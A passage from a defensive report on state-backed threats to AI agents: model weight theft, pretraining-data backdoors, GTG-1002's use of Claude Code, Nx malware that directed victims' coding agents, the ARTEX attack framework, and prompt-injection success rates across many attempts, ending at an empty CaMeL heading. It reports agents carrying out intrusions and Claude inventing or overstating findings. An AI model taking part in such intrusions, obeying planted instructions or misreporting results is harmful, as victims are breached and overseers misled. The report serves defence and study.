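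Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed threats needs more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security on which companies and government have to work together. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported by ProtoThema.

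Even full level 3 security would not be meant to stop a capable state. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security measures against organised criminals and insiders. States are far more capable than these attackers. In its 2024 study, RAND estimated that an amateur would have a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing weakness in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states would have a more than 80 per cent chance.

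None of this shows that a theft has taken place. The Israeli news site Ynet notes that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, because the developer would replace the model sooner if it learned of the theft.

### Checking training data and testing for backdoors

A developer can reduce the risk of poisoning by recording where its training data come from, preferring known sources and giving less weight to anonymous web pages. This makes a flood of new websites less useful to an attacker. But if 250 documents are enough for a simple backdoor, a filter has to catch almost every poisoned document among billions, and the plain statements used by Hu and colleagues look like any other technical text. Stricter selection also excludes material the model could have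 learned from. An organisation that uses someone else's model usually cannot check the training data at all.

Testers can examine the finished model, but they do not know which trigger would activate a backdoor. General tests missed the backdoors in Hu's experiment, and even a thorough search that finds nothing shows only that the triggers it tried had no effect. Souly and colleagues list backdoor detection among the problems that still need research.

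Tests in a realistic environment are more likely to find a backdoor aimed at a particular organisation. CrowdStrike recommends testing a coding agent in the environment where it will work, because general benchmarks are not enough. A ministry could run the agent many times on a closed copy of its systems, with the real folder names, locations and project titles. Such a test would probably have set off the file-path trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model. It would not find a trigger that is not yet in those systems, such as the name of a future project.

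Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what the agent does, since no one can guarantee clean data. In their experiment, the agent had to issue a command before any harm occurred, whatever the trigger, and the software around it could have blocked an unapproved download. Defenders can use this protection without knowing whether the model is poisoned. It is weaker against a coding agent that writes slightly insecure programs, because no single command looks wrong. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pretraining data can produce that behaviour.

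### What it costs to protect the weights

The basic measures against theft are well known. In 2024 RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, hiring outsiders to try to break in, and using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a processor is working on it. RAND thought companies could do all this within a year, but that few were doing it. It similarly estimated that the 262 measures of level 3 would take six to 12 months.

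Protection against a state takes longer and interferes more with the work. Rosen says the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can see, according to Free Press Journal. Researchers run fewer experiments when they need permission to reach a model or cannot install outside software next to it. Arnold (2025) points out in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres take years to build while models advance within months. To avoid falling behind its competitors, a company would have to train its best models before such a centre is ready, in places that a state may be able to enter.

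An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers, Ynet reports. Six weeks is enough time to repair known faults, but not to build a new kind of data centre.

Companies have little reason to tighten security much further on their own, because they would bear the delay while others would suffer much of the harm from a theft. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, therefore argues that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and its own security expertise. A binding rule would also delay a company's American competitors, but not developers abroad. Until security improves, organisations that use these models should plan for an attacker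 who has already practised on an exact copy.

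## State operators who give an agent its orders

An attacker can use a commercial agent against others without stealing the model, because anyone with an account can give it orders. The provider then has to work out from the requests whether the user is an intruder. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that a group was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

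### The September 2025 campaign

The operators targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They built a framework that ran several copies of Claude at once and connected them through MCP to ordinary security-testing tools. They disguised the purpose of the work, and Claude carried it out for some time before the sustained activity triggered detection.

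Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made a few decisions during each campaign, perhaps four to six according to Anthropic's shorter summary. Anthropic's full report gives example times for two of the stages below.

| Stage | What Claude did | What the operator decided |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Mapped the network and tested weaknesses (1 to 4 hours) | Whether to go ahead with the break-in (2 to 10 minutes) |
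| Going further | Collected login details and tried them on other systems | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Copied data and sorted it by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours) | What to take out of the network (5 to 20 minutes) |

In the two timed examples, the operator accounted for about 1 to 14 per cent of the total time. This roughly fits Anthropic's estimate, but Anthropic did not explain how it counted the work, and hours of machine time are a poor measure of effort. The estimate may also leave out the work of building the framework.

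Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

The group used mostly old techniques and relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Human hackers could have done the same work, but attacking so many organisations at once would have required a much larger team. The state's contribution is harder to identify. Anthropic found signs that the operators passed their access on to other teams for longer operations, as an intelligence service might, but criminals also sell access.

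Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* suggests that a state was testing automation piece by piece and accepted the risk of exposure. That risk was considerable because the group had left its instructions in an American company's records.

### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the internet addresses and file fingerprints that let other defenders search their networks for the same intruder. It also named no victims and did not explain why it attributed the campaign to China. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the lack of indicators. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than other users, who often get refusals and errors.

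Anthropic said in the report that it had shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some outsiders have seen more than the public has. It does not appear to have published the missing details since. It did correct the speed of the attack given in its summary, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic had the operators' prompts, so it was well placed to describe what Claude did, but it had less direct knowledge of what happened inside the victims' networks. It also sells Claude for cyber defence, a use its report recommends. Investigators have since recovered records of other AI-run intrusions, described below, which make the claim about Claude's independence more believable. Those records don't help confirm who GTG-1002 was, and the campaign's link to a state rests on Anthropic's account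 alone.

### Nx and orders to a victim's own agent

A month before Anthropic detected the campaign, other attackers carried out the Nx theft described earlier, using malware to instruct developers' own coding agents to search their computers for wallets and keys. The attackers had exploited a faulty automated workflow on GitHub to steal the token for publishing Nx, then used it to release malicious versions. Unlike PromptMink's packages, these versions did not depend on an agent choosing them.

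Malware usually carries its own search program, which a scanner may recognise. The Nx attackers replaced much of that program with a request in plain language. In an analysis that @IT summarises, Kaspersky points out that such a request can be worded in thousands of ways and in many languages.

Security software also monitors how programs behave. It would normally raise an alarm if a program, even an unknown one, searched large numbers of documents or tried to open the computer's password store. Similar activity is much less suspicious from a coding agent, which the organisation has approved and which routinely reads files. The best clue in the Nx case was probably that an installation script had launched the agent with its approval prompts switched off.

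Some agents refused the malware's instructions, but this helped only victims who happened to have installed a more cautious agent. The malware's developers apparently also had to make it wait for slow agents.

Nobody appears to have attributed the Nx theft to a state. The malware sent what it found to public GitHub repositories, where anyone could read it, and an intelligence service would probably have been more discreet. Using the victim's own agent could still suit a spy, because it leaves less foreign software behind for investigators to find. An agent can also look for documents about a particular negotiation, whatever their file names, though this advantage is an inference, since the Nx malware looked only for secrets of obvious value.

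### ARTEX, a framework that works with any model

Since July 2026, attackers have been able to download ARTEX, a framework like the one GTG-1002 had to build. It is a tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A developer known as Autumn-27, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as the Chinese engineer Li Puhua, released it on GitHub. ARTEX contains no AI model, so the user connects one and sets a goal. A group of agents then plans and carries out the attack.

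On 13 November the FBI warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, defence companies and other organisations. Some attackers had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI also described ARTEX as good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services.

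Most of the case detail in the FBI alert comes from companies, as YAC News points out in *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Microsoft investigated an attack on the backup service ConnectWise and attributed it to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft counted attempts to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers, and most of the targeting failed, according to Singh (2026) in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*. Several news reports misstate this figure as the number of customers the intruders gained access to.

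The best-documented espionage campaign with ARTEX was run by another group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China. In 11 days from 17 October, the group attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, defence companies and telecommunications providers. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders had continued their work inside nine of them. Its estimate that about 140 were compromised, reported in The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), is less certain because it includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. Vapor Panda's agents sometimes entered more than 1,500 commands an hour, whereas a human hacker typically enters up to 40.

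A state can use old intelligence to help an agent. In the same campaign, the operator gave agents targeting a Greek government body a file exported from the body's mail server in 2022. The file contained keys that nobody seems to have changed since, and the agents used them to read mailboxes, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). A criminal could buy stolen data too, but an intelligence service may hold years of it on the organisations that matter to it.

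Operators still intervened in Vapor Panda's intrusions, as they had in the 2025 campaign. Google has since found an operation with no human involvement in the intrusions. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that analysed software updates to find the flaws they fixed, then attacked organisations that had not yet installed them. The apparent targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. The operation was separate from ARTEX, and Google did not attribute it to a state.

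The agents have also continued to make mistakes. Check Point, an Israeli security company, found ten ARTEX installations whose databases were open to the internet. In one cryptocurrency campaign, the operator set 292 objectives and gave no further orders while the agents exchanged 400,791 messages. The agents found serious weaknesses but stole nothing. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that some agents had mistaken a normal reply from a service for a successful theft.

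### The suspected breaches of US agencies

On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that China-linked hackers were suspected of using ARTEX against the US government. It said they had breached an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and the Agriculture Department. Officials told the newspaper they were now "more confident" of the Chinese connection, according to Sambad English's *Report: China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool*.

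China denied involvement. Its embassy in Washington said that China opposes and cracks down on hacking, and accused others of using cyber security to smear it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

No US agency had publicly named a culprit by that evening. The FBI's November alert does not mention these breaches. A 30 November alert from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools, some at federal agencies, but does not name the victims or any countries. Microsoft has reported that several Chinese and North Korean state groups use ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon, which is known for spying on American telephone companies. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* notes that Microsoft's findings on a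 China-aligned group do not show that the group breached the agencies' systems.

The damage is also unclear. An official told the Associated Press that the CIA system had held no classified information and that the problem was solved. Nobody has said publicly whether the intruders took anything sensitive from the other two.

The use of ARTEX does little to identify an attacker. Anyone can run this Chinese-made tool with a Chinese model, and CrowdStrike thought that one person in China, with no confirmed link to the state, was probably behind a series of attacks on South Korean banks. The evidence on the US agencies is therefore mainly the judgement of unnamed officials, which may rest on intelligence they cannot publish.

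### What account monitoring can still do

Over ten days in September 2025, Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. A provider is well placed to do this because it can see one customer attacking many targets, while each target sees only the attack on itself. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Their users had applied AI to all 14 stages of an attack in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. The study covered only bans with enough detail to analyse, and the count can't be used to estimate how many attackers Anthropic missed.

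ARTEX makes it easier for operators to keep working after a model provider bans them. It can connect to models from Anthropic or OpenAI, or to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Check Point examined ten installations and saw safeguards respond only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5. That operator switched to more permissive Chinese models. Unit 42 found a lone attacker who ran another open framework on DeepSeek and had set up four other Chinese models.

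An attacker who runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no provider that could see its prompts or close its account. A state can afford the hardware more easily than most criminals can. *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* (Korea JoongAng Daily) reports that Vapor Panda may have done this to save money, since a single intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens.

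Attackers can also use someone else's account. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon observed ARTEX agents stealing the keys that give software access to AI models, then using those keys to pay for the search for more. Google describes underground services that pose as independent models but run on commercial ones. If a provider bans the account behind a stolen key, the attacker moves on to the next key, and a paying customer who may not know about the theft loses access.

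Organisations can make stolen keys less useful by restricting their permissions. Two researchers at Stony Brook University published 300 software packages containing decoy keys, and attackers emptied the linked OpenAI and Anthropic accounts. One OpenAI key was little used for weeks, then used for 143 requests in less than a day, perhaps because someone had sold it. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that nobody ran a model with the keys that had restricted permissions. A company whose agents need only a few functions loses little by restricting its keys this way, and a spending limit would cap the damage from its other keys.

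Monitoring is still worthwhile because it can push attackers towards weaker models. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, so a ban may set an attacker back by months without ending its operation. The benefit is smaller if a weaker model is already good enough, as it evidently was for Vapor Panda.

### Backdoors and traps for the attackers' agents

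Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October and denied any part in the attacks, but copies kept circulating. ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families of modified versions. Someone had added a backdoor to a ready-made copy on Docker Hub, a public software registry, that let outsiders control any computer that ran it. YAC News reports about 9,000 downloads and 62 installations visible on the internet in early November, with no public sign that anyone had used the backdoor.

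This is the same supply-chain problem that coding agents face, except that the victims are hackers. An attacker's computer may hold stolen passwords, lists of targets and the agents' full instructions. An intelligence service with a backdoor into that computer could collect the results of the attacker's intrusions, or launch its own attacks from there and let the attacker take the blame. It is not publicly known who planted this backdoor.

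Defenders can also exploit how these agents behave. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that ARTEX sends many requests in quick succession and by default does not try to hide its activity. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre therefore recommends decoys, such as false servers, which the agents are likely to touch. The British centre warns that future frameworks may be built for stealth. A patient state has more reason than most attackers to build one.

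### Sharing reports and limiting installed agents

When a provider bans an attacker, other companies benefit only if they hear about it. The FBI's ARTEX alert shows the value of sharing findings, since it relied on those of several companies. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies from some legal liability when they share them. FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called for the act's long-term renewal in October 2025 and argued that companies would share more if they saw the government act on their reports. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee were still asking for an extension in December 2026.

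Shared reports are too slow to stop an intrusion in progress. The FBI's alert came about three months after the first known misuse of ARTEX, and some of the intrusions took less than three hours. Reports are more useful when they include details that others can search for, but Anthropic's report did not include any. A description of the agents' behaviour is likely to stay useful for longer than a list of internet addresses, which operators can easily change.

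Even an organisation that detects an attack immediately may respond too late. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems notes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system takes an hour. Roth recommends removing every service, feature and long-lived key that people do not need, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). CISA advises choosing in advance who may cut off a system under attack. Both measures would also help against human intruders. CISA stresses that the new frameworks exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and at more organisations.

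To defend against an attack like Nx, an organisation can prevent its agents from running without approval and block their access to folders that hold keys. Administrators should set these limits centrally, because malware running with a developer's permissions could otherwise change them. The limits do not stop malware on the developer's computer from reading the files directly, without an agent, so it is safer to keep valuable keys off that computer or to issue keys that expire within hours.

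Logs can help distinguish an agent's normal work from a theft if they record which program started the agent, what it was told to do, which files it opened and where it sent data. Kaspersky warns that general monitoring software needs this context and special rules to interpret an agent's activity. CISA recommends storing logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. An organisation could also put a decoy key on each developer's computer. A coding agent might come across the key during ordinary work but would have no legitimate reason to log in with it, so any attempt would justify stopping the agent immediately.

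## How filters and training hold against repeated attempts

Logs and decoy keys can expose a misled agent only once it has begun to act. Developers also try to keep the model from obeying planted text by training it to ignore such text and by filtering what it reads. Both methods stop most attempts, but a state can make thousands, so even a low failure rate could let some succeed.

In training, the developer gives the model tasks in which web pages, files or e-mails contain planted instructions, and rewards it for finishing the user's task without following them. This reinforces the ranking of sources by authority described earlier, which engineers call an instruction hierarchy. In the Federal Register (2026), NIST lists instruction hierarchies among the new methods that organisations have begun to use alongside older ones, such as giving a program only the access it needs.

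A filter is a classifier separate from the model. Anthropic runs filters, which it calls probes, on tool results before the model acts on them. In Claude Code's default mode, a second classifier checks the actions the agent is about to take and blocks dangerous ones, so an attack has to get past both, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Fable 5.1 explains. EchoLeak's discoverers got past a filter that checked incoming content.

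A model may ignore a planted instruction in nine runs and follow it in the tenth, so its developer can say only how often the defence works. Spam filters and virus scanners also let some attacks through, but once a programmer has properly repaired a flaw in an ordinary program, the same malicious input fails every time.

### The US government's tests of January 2025

An early government test showed how misleading such a rate can be. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent comes across a planted instruction while doing an ordinary task.

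The strongest known attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace, and tried them on the remaining tasks. The best one succeeded in 81 per cent of cases. The new attacks also worked in three other simulations they weren't designed for, including a bank.

CAISI also chose five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious program or sending the user's largest files to a stranger, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent after one attempt to 80 per cent after 25.

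### Two public competitions

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger test with the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules, for prizes worth $171,800. Agents running on each of the 22 models tested failed repeatedly. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 per cent. The paper gives a higher overall rate, 12.7 per cent, because it counts successes per user session, not per attempt. By that measure, instructions planted in outside data succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for instructions typed directly to the agent.

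The organisers then built a collection of 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one attempt, the attacks made a model break between 20 and 60 per cent of the rules tested. With ten, the figure approached 100 per cent for most models. These attacks had all worked before, so the result mainly shows the value of a good collection, which an intelligence service could also build.

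Gray Swan held another competition later in 2025, this time only for indirect prompt injection. In most scenarios, participants also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's answer to its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It depended only weakly on a model's general ability, so a buyer cannot assume a more capable model is safer.

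The prizes came to $40,000, or less than $5 per success, excluding most of the cost of the participants' time. Skill mattered as well as effort. The researchers found five families of attack that worked in several scenarios with only small changes, and four of these each came from a single participant. The most versatile family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A well-funded service might therefore gain more by hiring a few highly skilled attackers than by making many more average attempts.

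Attempts that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time, the highest rate of any strategy. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models give text more authority when it sounds like the right speaker. Attackers can also adapt to filters. Dziemian and colleagues cite an October 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, which found that adapted attacks could easily get past defences with reported attack success rates of zero.

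### From one attempt to a thousand

The earlier calculation for 100 attempts works for any number. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The middle row of the table uses the 0.5 per cent success rate measured against Claude Opus 4.5.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
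|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

If a defence cuts the success rate of each attempt to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That may deter a hobbyist, but probably not an organisation with a hundred staff and a year to work on it.

### Rates for recent models

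Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI safety tests on 1 December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of cases respectively. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker targeting Argon would have about a 0.16 per cent chance of success per attempt and a 79 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

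Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, but it also does private testing for AI companies. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model nevertheless came last on prompt injection.

The tracker's rate of cheating on tasks, which was lowest for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, does not measure how well a model withstands hijacking. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-6 Sol, had 97.13 per cent resistance to indirect injection and 99.99 per cent to direct injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the remaining 2.87 per cent is the success rate per indirect attempt, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

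Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, are more detailed. Gray Swan tested the model with 1,804 attacks from its competitions. The chance of at least one success was 0.1 per cent after one attempt, 0.7 per cent after ten and 1.0 per cent after 15. Nobody had adapted these attacks to Fable 5.1, and Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

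Gray Swan therefore also used Shade, an automated attacker that improves through practice. It trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. The table shows the results for the stronger of two versions of Shade, with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no injection filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Scenarios broken, no filter | Scenarios broken, with filter |
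|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the filter reduced the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but it stopped every attempt in only two more scenarios. A customer who saw only the success rate per attempt would greatly overestimate the filter's protection against an attacker who can try 200 times.

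Attacks succeeded much less often in other tasks. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded. In a web browser, with both the injection filter and the check on actions switched on, none of 1,100 attempts did. If those attempts were independent, this result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 0.27 per cent. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would have a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The browser attacks also came from tests on an older model, so nobody had tailored them to these safeguards.

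*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in simulated office work. It claims to be the only known benchmark to have broken Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan also broke that model, with a success rate of 2.5 per cent. Both companies report that even the most resistant models sometimes fail.

### When an older model answers

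All of Shade's successes in the Fable 5.1 row came on requests that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic has another filter, meant to stop users from getting help with cyberattacks, and when it blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the request goes to Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64 per cent of requests in the coding test. None of the attacks succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

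A safeguard against misuse therefore seems to have made the product easier to hijack. The comparison is slightly unfair to Opus 4.8, because the filter reacts to what a request contains and may have passed on the requests with the weakest attacks. In the test with fixed attacks, the attacks succeeded about equally often against both models.

Fable 5.2, released in November, still falls back on Opus 4.8. It should do so less often than Fable 5.1, because in early testing it had about 60 per cent fewer cyber security blocks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An organisation that tests a product for prompt injection should still record which model answered each request, since it may not be the one named on the product.

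### When attempts are not independent

The formula for repeated attempts often predicts more successes than testers find. The technology site VentureBeat reports an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one success in 200 would be practically certain, but the measured rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. In a coding test, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

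The table compares several results with what we would expect if attempts were independent. The Fable 5.1 figures come from the weaker version of Shade, with the injection filter on. For Opus 4.5, the prediction assumes that participants spread their roughly 12,000 attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios that counted.

| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken if independent | Scenarios actually broken |
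|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, public competition | 0.5% | about 324 | 80% | 35% |

Average success rates hide large differences between scenarios. Suppose that attacks on half of an organisation's agents succeed 1 per cent of the time, and that attacks on the other half never succeed. 1,000 attempts on each agent would break about half of them, because repeated attempts don't help against the other half. Applying the average rate of 0.5 per cent to every agent would wrongly predict that 99.3 per cent would break.

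The formula can also underestimate an attacker who learns. In Gray Swan's later 2025 competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, but successes against several models rose faster for a time. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective method and were reusing it.

Attempts on different targets that use the same model are not independent either. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one e-mail to a thousand inboxes. Text that works on one assistant is more likely to work on the others, and a failure on one may mean that the attack fails on all of them.

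### Success before detection

So far the attacker has been able to fail any number of times without consequences. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability p, leads to detection with probability d, or does neither, and that detection ends the attack. The attacker continues until one of the two happens. The chance that success comes first is

p + (1 − p − d)p + (1 − p − d)²p + … = p/(p + d).

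If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding and a 5 per cent chance of being detected, and detection ends the attack, an attacker with an unlimited budget has a 0.5/5.5, or 9.1 per cent, chance of succeeding before being detected. Halving the success rate or doubling the detection rate lowers this to 4.8 per cent.

A filter that blocks attacks without raising an alert reduces p but leaves d at zero, so a persistent attacker still wins eventually wherever success is possible. The filter protects much better if each block leads to an investigation. For Fable 5.1, the filter reduced the stronger Shade's success rate from 56.9 to 12.8 per cent, which means that about 44 of every 100 attempts were blocked and would otherwise have succeeded. If each of those blocks had ended the attack, the attacker would have succeeded before being blocked only about 22.5 per cent of the time, as a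 rough average over the scenarios. When failed attempts had no consequences, Shade broke 90 per cent of the scenarios within 200 attempts.

Investigating every block takes a lot of work, however. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight per million web pages. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand would raise about 125 false alarms for each real injection. An organisation could instead investigate only blocks that involve its most sensitive agents, or look for repeated blocks from the same source.

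Detection also has to make further attempts harder. If the defender only closes an e-mail account, the attacker can open another. With ten fresh starts, each with the same 9.1 per cent chance of success, the attacker would have about a 61 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A state can supply plausible new identities more easily than most criminals can, but each detection gives the defender a sample of the attack and a reason to watch more closely.

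### Rehearsal on a private copy

An attacker who rehearses on a private copy of the target's agent, built on a stolen or open-weight model, can fail thousands of times with no risk of detection by the victim. Rehearsal also makes each attempt on the real target far more likely to succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked, they succeeded against the Claude and GPT models at least half the time. With a 50 per cent success rate and the same 5 per cent risk of detection, the probability that the attacker succeeds before being detected is 50/55, or 90.9 per cent. The 0.5 per cent success rate from the competition applies to attackers still searching for an attack, so it greatly understates the danger from one already found.

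The researchers reran the attacks in the same scenarios, but a real target's instructions, files and filters would differ from those of the copy. A rough copy may still be good enough. The 44 attacks in the collection that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models, and CAISI's attacks worked in simulations they were not designed for. But none of the collected attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, also worked on Opus 4.5.

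### What each real attempt risks

Defenders reply that these tests favour the attacker. Anthropic says that Shade practises on the same scenarios it will attack and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and every failed attempt adds to the risk of exposure. Participants in the later 2025 competition could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks in which the attacker gets one chance to influence the agent and can't respond to what it does.

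This reply is good when the attacker is a stranger, but weaker when the attacker is an intelligence service that has read the ministry's e-mails and knows which products the ministry uses. The competition's rates may then be closer to what the service could achieve, although the participants still had more information than most spies would.

Low success rates still hinder a state. A criminal who targets 10,000 companies with a success rate of 0.5 per cent can expect about 50 victims, and does not care which ones. An intelligence service that wants access to one ministry cannot make up for failing there by succeeding elsewhere. Each real attempt may also reveal a technique that took months to develop, and the provider can then train the next model against it or add it to a filter for all customers. The service may therefore save the technique for a more important target.

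Better tests would make these costs easier to estimate. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents deployed in companies' products. Organisations can ask suppliers for attack success rates after 1, 10 and 200 attempts, with the filters on and off, and for the share of failed attempts that would have raised an alarm. Where a single successful attack would be intolerable, they also need defences that do not rely on the model's judgement, because none of the published rates justifies assuming that every attempt will fail.

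## CaMeL and other designs that limit what a misled agent can do

Filters and training make a model less likely to obey planted text, while other defences assume that it will. Dehghantanha tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, so protection has to come from the software around the model. That software can prevent untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. It applies the same rule every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed attack and has to find a gap in the rule.

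The underlying method, information-flow control, is older than language models. The software labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and checks them before the data can have an effect.

### How CaMeL works

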